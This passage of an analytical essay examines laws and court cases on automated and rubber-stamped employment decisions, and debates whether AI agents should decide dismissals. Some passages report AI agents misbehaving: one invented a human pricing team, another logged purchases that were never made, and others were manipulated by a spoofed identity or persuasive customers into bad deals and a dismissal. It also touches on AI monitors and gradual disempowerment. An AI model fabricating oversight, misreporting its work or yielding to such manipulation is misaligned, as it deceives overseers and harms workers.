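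The contract exception matters to the applicant in 400th place. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that automation may be necessary when, for example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically draw up a shortlist without first sifting them by machine. Such a large number of applications makes it unlikely that anyone will read a particular one, and also helps the employer justify not reading it.

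The word "solely" offers another way around Article 22. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) considers a bank employee who refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation, and notes that one could argue the article doesn't apply because a person refused the loan. On that reading, Article 22 wouldn't cover any of the sixty dismissals that the warehouse manager approved on a Friday, each with a click.

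The 2018 guidelines reject this. They require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. They also warn companies against inventing human involvement to escape the rule. This is close to substantive review, although the guidelines don't mention time. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

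### When the score is the decision

The CJEU's case involved a woman, called OQ in the judgment, who had failed to get a loan in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay. When OQ asked about her score, the agency told her the
score and outlined how it was calculated, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

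Those customers generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so a lender that refused a loan couldn't explain the refusal. SCHUFA could have explained it, but said it had made no decision. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If a score plays such a "determining role", the agency has made an automated decision, whatever the bank does next.

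The court's reasoning is close to the idea of decisive use, because it looked at how far lenders followed the score, not at who formally refused the loan. The reasoning also applies to a system that filters people out, since the finding concerned only low scores and didn't depend on whether a high score guaranteed a loan. In the warehouse company's hiring, a low rank likewise means rejection, while a high rank only sends the application to the manager.

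Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses, however, that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The court took that finding as given and didn't examine how any bank had reviewed an application. A manager who checks every file against the roster and agrees with excellent software 98 times in 100 would have much the same record as the banks. The judgment doesn't settle whether the software's recommendation would still count as the decision when she has reviewed it this carefully.

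The court's reasoning also relied on a three-party arrangement. An employer that buys its rankings from an outside company is in much the same position as the banks. An employer that runs its own software can't say that somebody else holds the explanation, so that part of the argument doesn't apply, although the software may determine the outcome just as firmly. The court did not forbid credit scoring. It sent the case back to Germany to settle the remaining issue of whether national law validly authorised the practice.

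### What Uber said its reviewers did

Uber sent four drivers messages saying it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details, and Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final. They sued under the GDPR. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber argued that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision under internal protocols that required them to analyse facts besides those from the software.

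According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. As described, this is a good arrangement because it provides specialists, information from outside the software and a second reviewer who can block the decision. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description and found that the human involvement had been meaningful. An Uber spokesperson welcomed the ruling and told Vice, in *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*, that Uber took deactivations "extremely seriously with manual reviews by our specialist team".

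On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the drivers. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the case, quotes the court's view that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers in Kraków had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide. There was also no sign that Uber had let the three drivers give their side.

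The remaining driver lost. Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which the court thought made human intervention plausible enough. (The press release describes all four as "effectively robo-fired", but BDK Advokati's account is more precise.)

The two courts heard much the same description of the review but disagreed about how much proof Uber had to provide. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its reviewers in Kraków did more than approve files unread. The judges had not observed the reviewers, so this finding is weaker evidence about what the reviewers did, but it is quite strong evidence about the assurance of human review. Uber, a large company with a great deal to lose, didn't even establish what training its reviewers had. It argued that disclosing its anti-fraud methods would help people get round them, but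 disclosing its staff's qualifications would hardly do that.

The ruling doesn't establish whether the drivers had committed fraud, because the court was applying data protection law. It does suggest that a company that wants a court to find its human review credible should keep records of things such as the reviewers' qualifications, how often they speak to the person affected, and how often those conversations change the result.

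An interview is sensible evidence to look for, since the person may have information the software lacks. But it is easy to stage, because a manager can decide the outcome first and then hold a ten-minute call that still appears in the log. According to Andon Labs, the dismissed worker in San Francisco had also had several conversations.

### Less explanation for people with a reviewer

The appeal court ruled on the same day in two related cases about how Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, used drivers' data. Ola's drivers wanted to know how it calculated their "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles, which it used to allocate work. In 2021 the district court had ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. The appeal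 court ordered further disclosure and held that trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to that explanation to fully automated decisions. If an algorithm does most of the analysis but a person makes the final decision, the worker may have no right to learn how the algorithm reached its result. A company that adds a reviewer and persuades a court that the reviewer has a real influence on decisions can escape both the prohibition and the duty to explain. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 upheld a request for information even though the decision wasn't fully automated.

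Article 22 can also apply to decisions that nobody could realistically review one by one. The appeal court held that Uber's automated pricing, taken as a whole, significantly affected drivers because successive fares determine what they earn. Rechtspraak.nl's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a collective claim from 2026, alleging that Uber's automated setting of pay and allocation of rides violate Article 22 and fit none of its exceptions. If the claim succeeds, having a person approve each fare would be impractical, so Uber would have to find a valid exception or give people control over the pricing rules.

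Winning a ruling didn't guarantee that drivers got the information quickly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a €584,000 penalty in October 2023, after Uber failed to comply.

### A fine of €825 million

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, reports that the case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that, without human intervention, Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated others with low customer ratings.

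Uber rejects part of this and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The events date from 2018 to 2022, so they don't show how Uber treats drivers now.

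The fine is of little use for judging rubber-stamped reviews, because the authority found that there had been no review at all and so didn't have to assess the quality of one. The fraud suspensions also raise the issue of timing. A driver suspended on a Monday loses three days of earnings even if a careful reviewer restores the account on Thursday. Uber's promise that humans review permanent deactivations doesn't cover temporary suspensions like this one.

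### Laws that define the reviewer

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22, but only for people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account or contract, or any other decision that harms them as much, even if they have consented to automated decisions. Platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee their automated systems and override those systems' decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this job, which gives them some protection when they disagree with the software.

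The Directive also gives workers rights after a decision is made. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. These rights also apply when a system only supported the decision, which avoids the gap that Metikoš describes. Mondaq's *A Deep Dive Into The EU Platform Work Directive* notes that platforms must tell workers about automated and semi-automated decision-making by their first working day.

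The Directive's presumption of employment may help some workers more. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that where a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume an employment relationship unless the platform disproves it. Employees can usually challenge both the grounds for a dismissal and the way the employer reached it. A driver who counts as an employee could argue that there was no fraud without first showing that a computer made the accusation.

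EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most were set to miss the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted, and that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that the Commission urged governments to act swiftly. Until they do, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, so a driver in Germany still has to rely on Article 22.

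The EU's AI Act covers far more workplaces but requires less. It classes AI as high-risk when it is used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation or decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

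Both articles require a person who could intervene, but neither requires that person to make the decision. Their goal of making the person aware of automation bias is modest, since experimenters have found general warnings of little use. The EU has postponed these duties for employment and benefits systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that meeting them won't prove compliance with Article 22. On the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, an employer could appoint a trained overseer with full authority and still leave the decision to the software.

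Britain has moved in the other direction. In 2023 Worker Info Exchange warned that a bill then before Parliament would strip workers of the protections the drivers had just won. That bill failed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change, which took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

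The wording is better than "solely" because it makes plain that a token signature does not count, but it now has weaker consequences. An employer may let software dismiss someone without any human involvement, though stricter conditions apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must inform the worker and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Ordinary unfair dismissal law still applies, at least to workers who qualify for it.

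Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and reports that 12 of them explicitly give people a right to human intervention afterwards. This right puts little burden on an employer if hardly anyone uses it, as happened with appeals in Michigan.

California's privacy regulations contain the most concrete definition. They count a human as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, a business must notify people in advance and generally either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. In hiring, it need not offer either if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system works for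 that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

A separate California bill, SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act," would have gone further by barring employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer relying mainly on software would have needed a reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The legislature passed the bill in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting to its breadth. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026.

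| Rule | Must a human decide beforehand? | What the reviewer needs | What people can request afterwards | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with three exceptions | Authority, competence and all relevant data, under the guidelines | Human intervention and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, to restrict, suspend or end an account | Competence, training, authority and protection from reprisals | Reasons and a human review | Deadline passed; three countries had acted by late November |
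| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, but someone must be able to intervene | Competence, training, authority and support | These two articles give no right to a review | Employment duties postponed to December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | No, with limits for sensitive data | Involvement must be "meaningful" | Human intervention and a chance to contest | In force |
| California privacy rules | No, but a real reviewer exempts the business | Understanding, relevant information and authority | An appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | Compliance due on 1 January 2027 |
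| California's SB 7 | Yes, for discipline and dismissal | The output and other relevant information | No general right of appeal | Vetoed in 2025 |

### Sixty clicks under each rule

Suppose the warehouse manager approves her sixty Friday dismissals without opening a file. Under the guidelines to Article 22, the company has made sixty automated decisions. But a dismissed worker sees only a letter with the manager's name on it, and the log records sixty approvals by someone with the authority to refuse. He would have to suspect that she never reviewed his case, bring a claim, and come before judges who, like the appeal court in Amsterdam, expect the company to prove that the review was genuine.

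A platform in the same position could argue that it had complied with the Directive because a human made every decision. The Directive doesn't define how much thought that requires. Courts may well borrow the idea of a symbolic act from the Uber case. They could also rely on the duty to employ enough staff. A platform with one reviewer for thousands of drivers would struggle to defend itself, though the Directive sets no maximum caseload.

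The AI Act is easier to satisfy in this way. The company can train the manager, tell her about automation bias and give her a button that stops the system, even if she never presses it.

In Britain and California, the sixty clicks wouldn't count as meaningful involvement, so the company would have to give its workers the safeguards for automated decisions. In Britain, a worker could then ask for human intervention, but the company might respond by having someone glance at the same screen again. In principle, California's rules are harder to evade because they require the reviewer to analyse relevant information besides the output. But the reviewer would have to recognise that the roster was relevant, and an outsider would need some record to confirm that she had opened it.

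None of these laws sets a minimum review time for each case or requires employers to test reviewers with planted errors. Michigan's human verification requirement, adopted after the MiDAS scandal, has the same weakness. Measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch would give a court better evidence than the company's description of its own procedures.

### American lawsuits that look at the outcome

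Under United States discrimination law, by contrast, an employer can be liable for discriminatory results whether a person or a program produced them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that software from Workday helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. He is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

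Workday denies discriminating and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA said of the banks. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if the allegations are true, Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claim as a group. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates.

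Participation is a lower standard than the "determining role" in the CJEU's ruling. Under it, an employer's final say wouldn't automatically protect a vendor. Mobley still has to prove discrimination, however, and an applicant whom software rejected for a bad but non-discriminatory reason would have no claim of this kind.

In a similar dispute over dismissals, 26 current and former Meta employees sued the company on 13 July 2026 over layoffs that had affected roughly 8,000 people in May. According to *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Hart, they allege that Meta ranked staff with AI-assisted systems that used measures such as performance ratings, code contributions and use of AI tools, and that these systems treated protected leave as low productivity. One plaintiff alleges that her score for adopting AI fell because the system counted her leave as a gap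 in use.

Meta disputes this and says human business leaders, not AI, selected people using documented, neutral criteria. On 17 July Judge William Orrick denied the employees emergency relief, though he saw "serious questions" for the parties to investigate. The court hadn't decided whether the allegations were true.

Even if Meta is right that people made every selection, that wouldn't fully answer the complaint. Managers who rely on accurate figures for employees' output can still penalise someone for twelve weeks of protected leave if nobody has adjusted the figures. Holland & Hart advise employers to check whether reviewers understand how a ranking was produced, whether it accounts for protected absences, and whether they have real authority to override it. California's employment regulations, which the plaintiffs invoke, took effect in October 2025 and also cover software that only assists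 a human decision, so an employer can't avoid them just by having a person sign off.

The alleged error is almost the same as the one in the hypothetical warehouse. Meta's employees can bring their claim because the law protects medical and family leave. It doesn't protect training new starters, and in most American states an employer may dismiss someone for a mistaken reason as long as the reason isn't unlawful. The warehouse worker could therefore have no case even with proof that the software was wrong and the manager never looked.

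## The arguments over giving an AI agent the final decision

Where the law lets an employer dismiss someone based solely on software output, the employer must decide on other grounds whether to keep a human in charge of the decision. Many of the arguments for letting an AI agent make the final decision come from people thinking about insurance premiums or computer security, and these arguments need some adjustment before they apply to decisions about someone's job.

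### Like cases, different managers

Two workers with the same record can fare differently because they have different managers, or because one manager slept badly. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. Executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A fixed formula gives the same answer every time for the same record, which benefits workers who would otherwise have had the harsher manager.

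The book splits error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread around that average. Suppose, with invented figures, that managers at the warehouse set yearly pay awards that are right on average but typically $1,000 too high or too low. Software that underpays everyone by exactly $600 has a much lower mean squared error, 360,000 against 1,000,000. But across 200 workers the managers' errors roughly cancel out, while the software's add up to $120,000 a year in the company's favour. Defenders of the software can fairly reply that a uniform error is easier to find and correct than a scattered one, though the company may have little incentive to look for an error that saves it money.

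An AI agent can also be inconsistent, unlike a fixed formula. GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of Andon Labs' replays and would have let the same worker, with the same record, keep the job in the rest. An employer could run the model three times and follow the majority, which would lower that 20% to about 10%. It could also ask three managers to judge separately and combine their answers, as Kahneman and colleagues recommend. Their argument is a good reason not to leave a dismissal to a single manager's impression, but it supports giving software the final decision only if software is the cheapest way to be consistent.

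### Decisions that someone can replay

Software can judge the same case again with a different name on the file and no memory of its first decision, which a manager can't do. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software could therefore make discrimination easier to detect, provided that the law makes companies keep the necessary records. Andon Labs replayed the dismissal on seven models, which is a small example of how a decision can be rerun.

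Replaying an agent's decision tests its reasoning but relies on the facts in the record, which may be wrong. After the July dismissal, another employee told Luna they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna logged this as "no issue". Anyone who replayed a later decision about that employee would start from this incorrect entry. The mistake favoured the employee, but a replay would also repeat mistakes that count against workers, such as the warehouse's "idle time".

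Agents can also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent, built on a small OpenAI model, that ran office vending machines. When Petersson asked who made sure its prices were fair, the agent described a pricing and finance team, named four people, and said at least two of the team's roles reviewed every price change. It had made up the whole team, so the usual assurance of human review was false in this case. Models have improved since then, but in June 2026 Lichtenberg reported that another Andon Labs agent, overloaded with requests, had recorded items as bought when they weren't. An employer who wants to rely on a log should take it from systems the agent can't write to, such as the door lock or the payroll.

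Human managers are biased, which is another argument for giving an AI agent the final decision. In the web developer experiment, evaluators rated women lower when they saw names but no AI score. But Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below a man's, Success reported, a gap of $3,120 a year at thirty hours a week. An employer can correct a figure like that in an afternoon, while changing a manager's habits may take years, but workers benefit only if somebody checks the figures.

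### The reviewer as false comfort

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, often halted with error messages that explained little. Operators pressed P to continue, some of them dozens or hundreds of times a day, until pressing it was no longer a meaningful check. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, recounts how one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

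Eric Brandwine, a vice-president of security at Amazon, makes a similar case about AI agents. He says humans "are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, *Amazon VP argues human-in-the-loop AI governance is flawed because humans are inconsistent*). In a report by CCStartup, he says people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes a move in cybersecurity from humans in the loop to AI that humans oversee.

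On this view, a nominal reviewer can be worse than none, because she slows the decision and her signature reassures people who might otherwise have insisted on better testing. But a company whose reviewers fail can remove either the reviewer or the software. Green, who also thinks people oversee algorithms badly, wants agencies to justify using the algorithm in the first place. Brandwine's point also concerns repetition, so it applies to the manager with sixty dismissals on a Friday much more than to one who gets three a year.

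How a slow review affects a worker depends on whether they are paid during it. A driver suspended without pay loses money each day the review takes, while a worker who stays on the payroll until the review ends earns a few more days' wages.

### Can Andon Labs hold both positions?

Andon Labs is more sceptical of human reviewers than most. It writes on its Y Combinator profile that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", and its job advertisement on the same site describes protocols to align and control the models as the only software a company will still need. Yet when it opened its shop, it said that no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone. In the launch post, as quoted by blooloop, it then predicts that humans will have to leave the loop and that "such guarantees will be intractable".

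The two statements are consistent if the promise describes the present and the "mirage" describes what happens at scale. In August 2025 the company had seven vending machines and could read almost every conversation with customers. But it could no longer read all the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, so it had other AI models search for misconduct. Those monitors saw only short stretches of text and often couldn't check whether an agent was telling the truth. Oversight would be even harder for a person with a thousand shops to watch.

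But "mirage" is too strong a word for human review in Andon Labs' own deployments. Pranksters copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent asked MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer with a pretend budget of $1 million. Andon Labs wrote that it would keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions "until we are certain that the models and our control systems are robust". That position is more sensible than either slogan, though the company doesn't explain how it would determine that they are robust.

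The prediction that guarantees will become intractable is harder to accept. Reviewing every decision gets harder with each new shop, but guaranteeing people's pay doesn't require anyone's attention, because payroll software can handle ten thousand contracts as easily as three. Andon Labs could stop using reviewers entirely and still promise that no worker loses income because of an AI's decision. The guarantee costs more as the staff grows, and a company might choose not to pay for it.

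### Someone who can answer, and relent

Ibrahim Diallo lost his job because a former manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system, and automated systems then carried out the dismissal. His managers couldn't explain the dismissal or overrule it. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* blames crude software and argues that real AI, with some knowledge of personnel matters, could have saved his job. Such an AI might have noticed the lapsed contract, but Diallo also needed somebody with the power to reverse the mistake, and more intelligent software wouldn't have given his managers that power.

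The Next Web points out that liability is harder to assign when no person or company is responsible for the agent, and reports that Petersson expects AIs to become employers. For now, a company is responsible, and the law can make it pay whether a person or an AI chose the dismissal. This answers the worry about compensation, but it doesn't give the worker a person who has to explain the decision to him and might feel uncomfortable doing so. Large employers also avoid that conversation without AI, by sending a letter from a personnel department in another city.

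Some legal scholars think a person has a claim to a human decision even if a machine would decide more accurately. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A manager who dismisses someone knows that she could be dismissed too, but an AI agent has no livelihood to lose. They wrote mainly about courts, where the argument is most persuasive. It is weaker for employment, because the owner of a family business can't be dismissed either, and few people think he should therefore be barred from dismissing anyone.

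Huq doubts there is a general right of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mostly about the state, he argues that human decisions can be as opaque and flawed as automated ones, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better. For the warehouse worker, calibration would mean that the software had a low, known error rate that was no higher for some groups than for others. The software could still be wrong about him, and it couldn't take account of the weeks he spent training new starters unless he had some way to mention them.

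An agent could also hear his case. It might check the roster faster than the manager would, and it could be lenient, as Luna was when it let months of lateness pass. So the claim to be heard is partly a practical one, about whether the listener gets the facts and is allowed to change the outcome. If an agent met both conditions, only the moral claim would remain, that a person should make the decision. The European survey suggests that many people agree with that claim, since far more respondents trusted AI's accuracy at work than accepted automatic firing. But this doesn't mean that every shift change needs a human decision.

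### One mistake at every employer

Suppose that a group of applicants are all suitable for the same five jobs, and that each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, about one applicant in 400 is rejected by all five. If all five use the same software with the same settings, 30% of applicants are rejected by all five. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with shared software they all fall on the same people.

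Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that the main wrong is systematic exclusion, where many employers reject a person because they use the same algorithm. An arbitrary rejection by one employer leaves the others open. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can lose too. A shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement, because no one gets a second opinion on the candidates it misjudges. *From Hire to Fire* recounts the more than 100 rejections in *Mobley v. Workday*, which could have come from one repeated mistake or from many separate decisions.

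Applicants also face the same human prejudice at one employer after another, and prejudice is harder to correct than a software error. A vendor that finds an error in its model can correct it for every customer in a day. Employers could also vary the models they use, or choose at random among candidates whose scores are nearly equal. A human reviewer at each company helps only if she reads the applications the software ranked low.

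### Whoever writes to the agent

Luna went from a warning to a dismissal after two messages from a staff member. Customers have swayed the company's other agents even more. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 after a customer told it to "do the math correctly", and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. If an agent that controlled the rota were as easily swayed, the most persuasive worker would get the best shifts, and a colleague with a grudge could do serious damage.

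This is partly a fault of older models. Lichtenberg describes how an editor at Fortune, in a trial before a June 2026 conference, showed an agent a forged letter on hotel letterhead, and the agent refused to comply. Human managers also have favourites who know how to talk to them, but a manager usually knows who is speaking. The pranksters who copied a Slack profile succeeded because the system showed the agent only a display name. An employer can fix that with identity checks, and can keep anyone with a stake in a worker's case away from the agent's conversations about that worker's conduct. Preventing the employer from manipulating the agent is much harder, because the employer controls its instructions.

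### Harder bosses

Petersson worries that AI developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and that nobody would want to work for a boss like that. According to News Anyway, he also told Business Insider that the shop hadn't shown AI to be more ruthless or worse for the employee. The two views are consistent because his comment about the shop refers to July, while his worry is about future models.

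The safety report points to one way the change might happen. Its agents gave away too much to please customers, and Andon Labs found that reminding them of their profit goal counteracted this. Owners have an obvious reason to do the same with an agent that forgives every late arrival. The correction could be proper, since the shop was losing money and somebody had to open it on time. But an agent that learns to put more weight on profit when dealing with customers may do the same with staff, unless its owner limits how it may treat them.

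In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do production tasks in a workplace built in the video game Minecraft. The AI manager rated them lower than human managers did and cut their wages by 40%, yet their motivation and sense of fairness didn't suffer, apparently because they reacted less emotionally to a machine's decisions. People who depended on their wages would probably mind more. But if the finding holds outside the game, workers might complain less about a harsh AI boss than about a harsh human one.

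### The slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI takes over the work and then the decisions, institutions depend less on people, and people become less able to correct institutions that have stopped serving them. This could happen without any AI seizing power. For example, an employer might have sensible reasons to let an agent set the rota this year and decide dismissals the next, and its competitors might then do the same to keep their costs down.

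A common reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and that they could use AI systems to defend their interests if those systems reliably did what their users wanted. Kulveit argued in the essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that such replies tend to move the problem elsewhere. For example, someone worried about the economy counts on the state without explaining what would keep it responsive to its citizens once it no longer needed their work.

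The argument is a forecast, and one AI-run shop is little evidence for or against it. Nor does the argument make any single dismissal wrong. But it counts against token sign-off as much as against full automation, because a manager who approves everything has already given up the influence that Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep.

### What the developers require

On paper, both companies whose models appear most often in these cases forbid fully automated employment decisions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, dated 12 November 2026 by the tracking site ConductAtlas in *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" an AI's employment recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience and the authority to change the result, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. The rule covers rejecting candidates,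 changing shifts, hours or pay, and terminating workers.

This is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update*, which limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses. An agent running on Claude that changed rotas without approval, as Luna described doing in the spring, would now generally break the policy.

However, the requirements don't apply when the model carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without judging the individual. If the warehouse company set a minimum pick rate and had Claude dismiss everyone below it, the company could argue that the model had exercised no judgement. The worker who spent four weeks training others would then lose his job without any review.

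OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of those areas. A copy saved in November 2025 had "decisions" in place of "actions". The new word suits agents, which can choose whom to dismiss, send the letter and close the payroll record. But OpenAI doesn't specify what the reviewer must know or be able to do, so clicking to approve sixty dismissals in one day might count as review. OpenAI also reserves the right to grant exceptions to specific partners.

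Developers enforce these conditions of use by warning customers or ending their access. A dismissed worker can report a breach to the developer, but the policies don't entitle him to a new decision. The developer also can't easily notice rubber-stamping, because the approval usually happens in the employer's software.

The documents that guide the models' behaviour are more general. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts not undermining human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims for now, because the model's values may be flawed. In it, Anthropic also urges great caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people couldn't take back, and hopes that Claude would decline power it shouldn't have. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, lists human agency among five values and makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Both documents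 are meant to keep people in charge of AI. In a shop, those people are the owners, so an agent that faithfully carries out an owner's wish to dismiss a worker may satisfy either document without doing anything to protect the worker's agency.

### Authority that depends on the stakes

Darapaneni and colleagues and Reid and colleagues hold different versions of a graded position between requiring a person for every decision and requiring one for none. Under this position, the agent gets more authority when a decision is easy to undo and does little harm, when an appeal would work, and when whoever runs the agent bears the consequences of its mistakes.

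Wikipedia has a similar arrangement for ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism. ClueBot caught about 70% of the vandalism but sometimes undid honest contributors' edits. After they objected, its developers limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). The arrangement works well there because an editor can restore a wrongly removed sentence intact.

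The last condition gets less attention than reversibility but may matter as much. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The company paid for the eggs, so it had good reason to prevent a repeat. But if Mona turns away a good barista after a short phone call, the company may never notice the mistake.

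| Decision | Can the employer undo it? | Would an appeal work? | Who bears a mistake? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two shifts by agreement | Yes, until the shift starts | Yes, within hours | Mostly the employer | The agent |
| Cutting someone's pay | Yes, with back pay | Only if the worker complains | The worker, until repaid | A person, before it takes effect |
| Rejecting an application | Rarely, once the job is filled | Hardly | The applicant | A person, but few employers could read every file |
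| Dismissing a worker | Seldom in full | Yes, if it comes first | The worker | A person who has heard the worker |

The shift swap is the strongest case for giving an agent the final decision. If both workers want it and the shop stays staffed, a manager's approval only adds delay. A worker who is refused may have a hospital appointment, so he should be able to appeal to a person the same day. The agent also needs a limit on the total hours it can cut from a worker's week, because ten changes that each remove an hour amount to a pay cut, even if none of them looks like a livelihood decision on its own.

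A pay cut can't be fully reversed, because repaying the money with interest doesn't undo a missed rent payment. The experiment by Dong and colleagues also gives a reason not to rely on complaints, since people may accept a decision from a machine that they would have disputed with a manager. One remedy is to keep the old pay in place until a person has reviewed the cut and the worker has had time to object. The employer, which controls how long any delay lasts, then pays for it.

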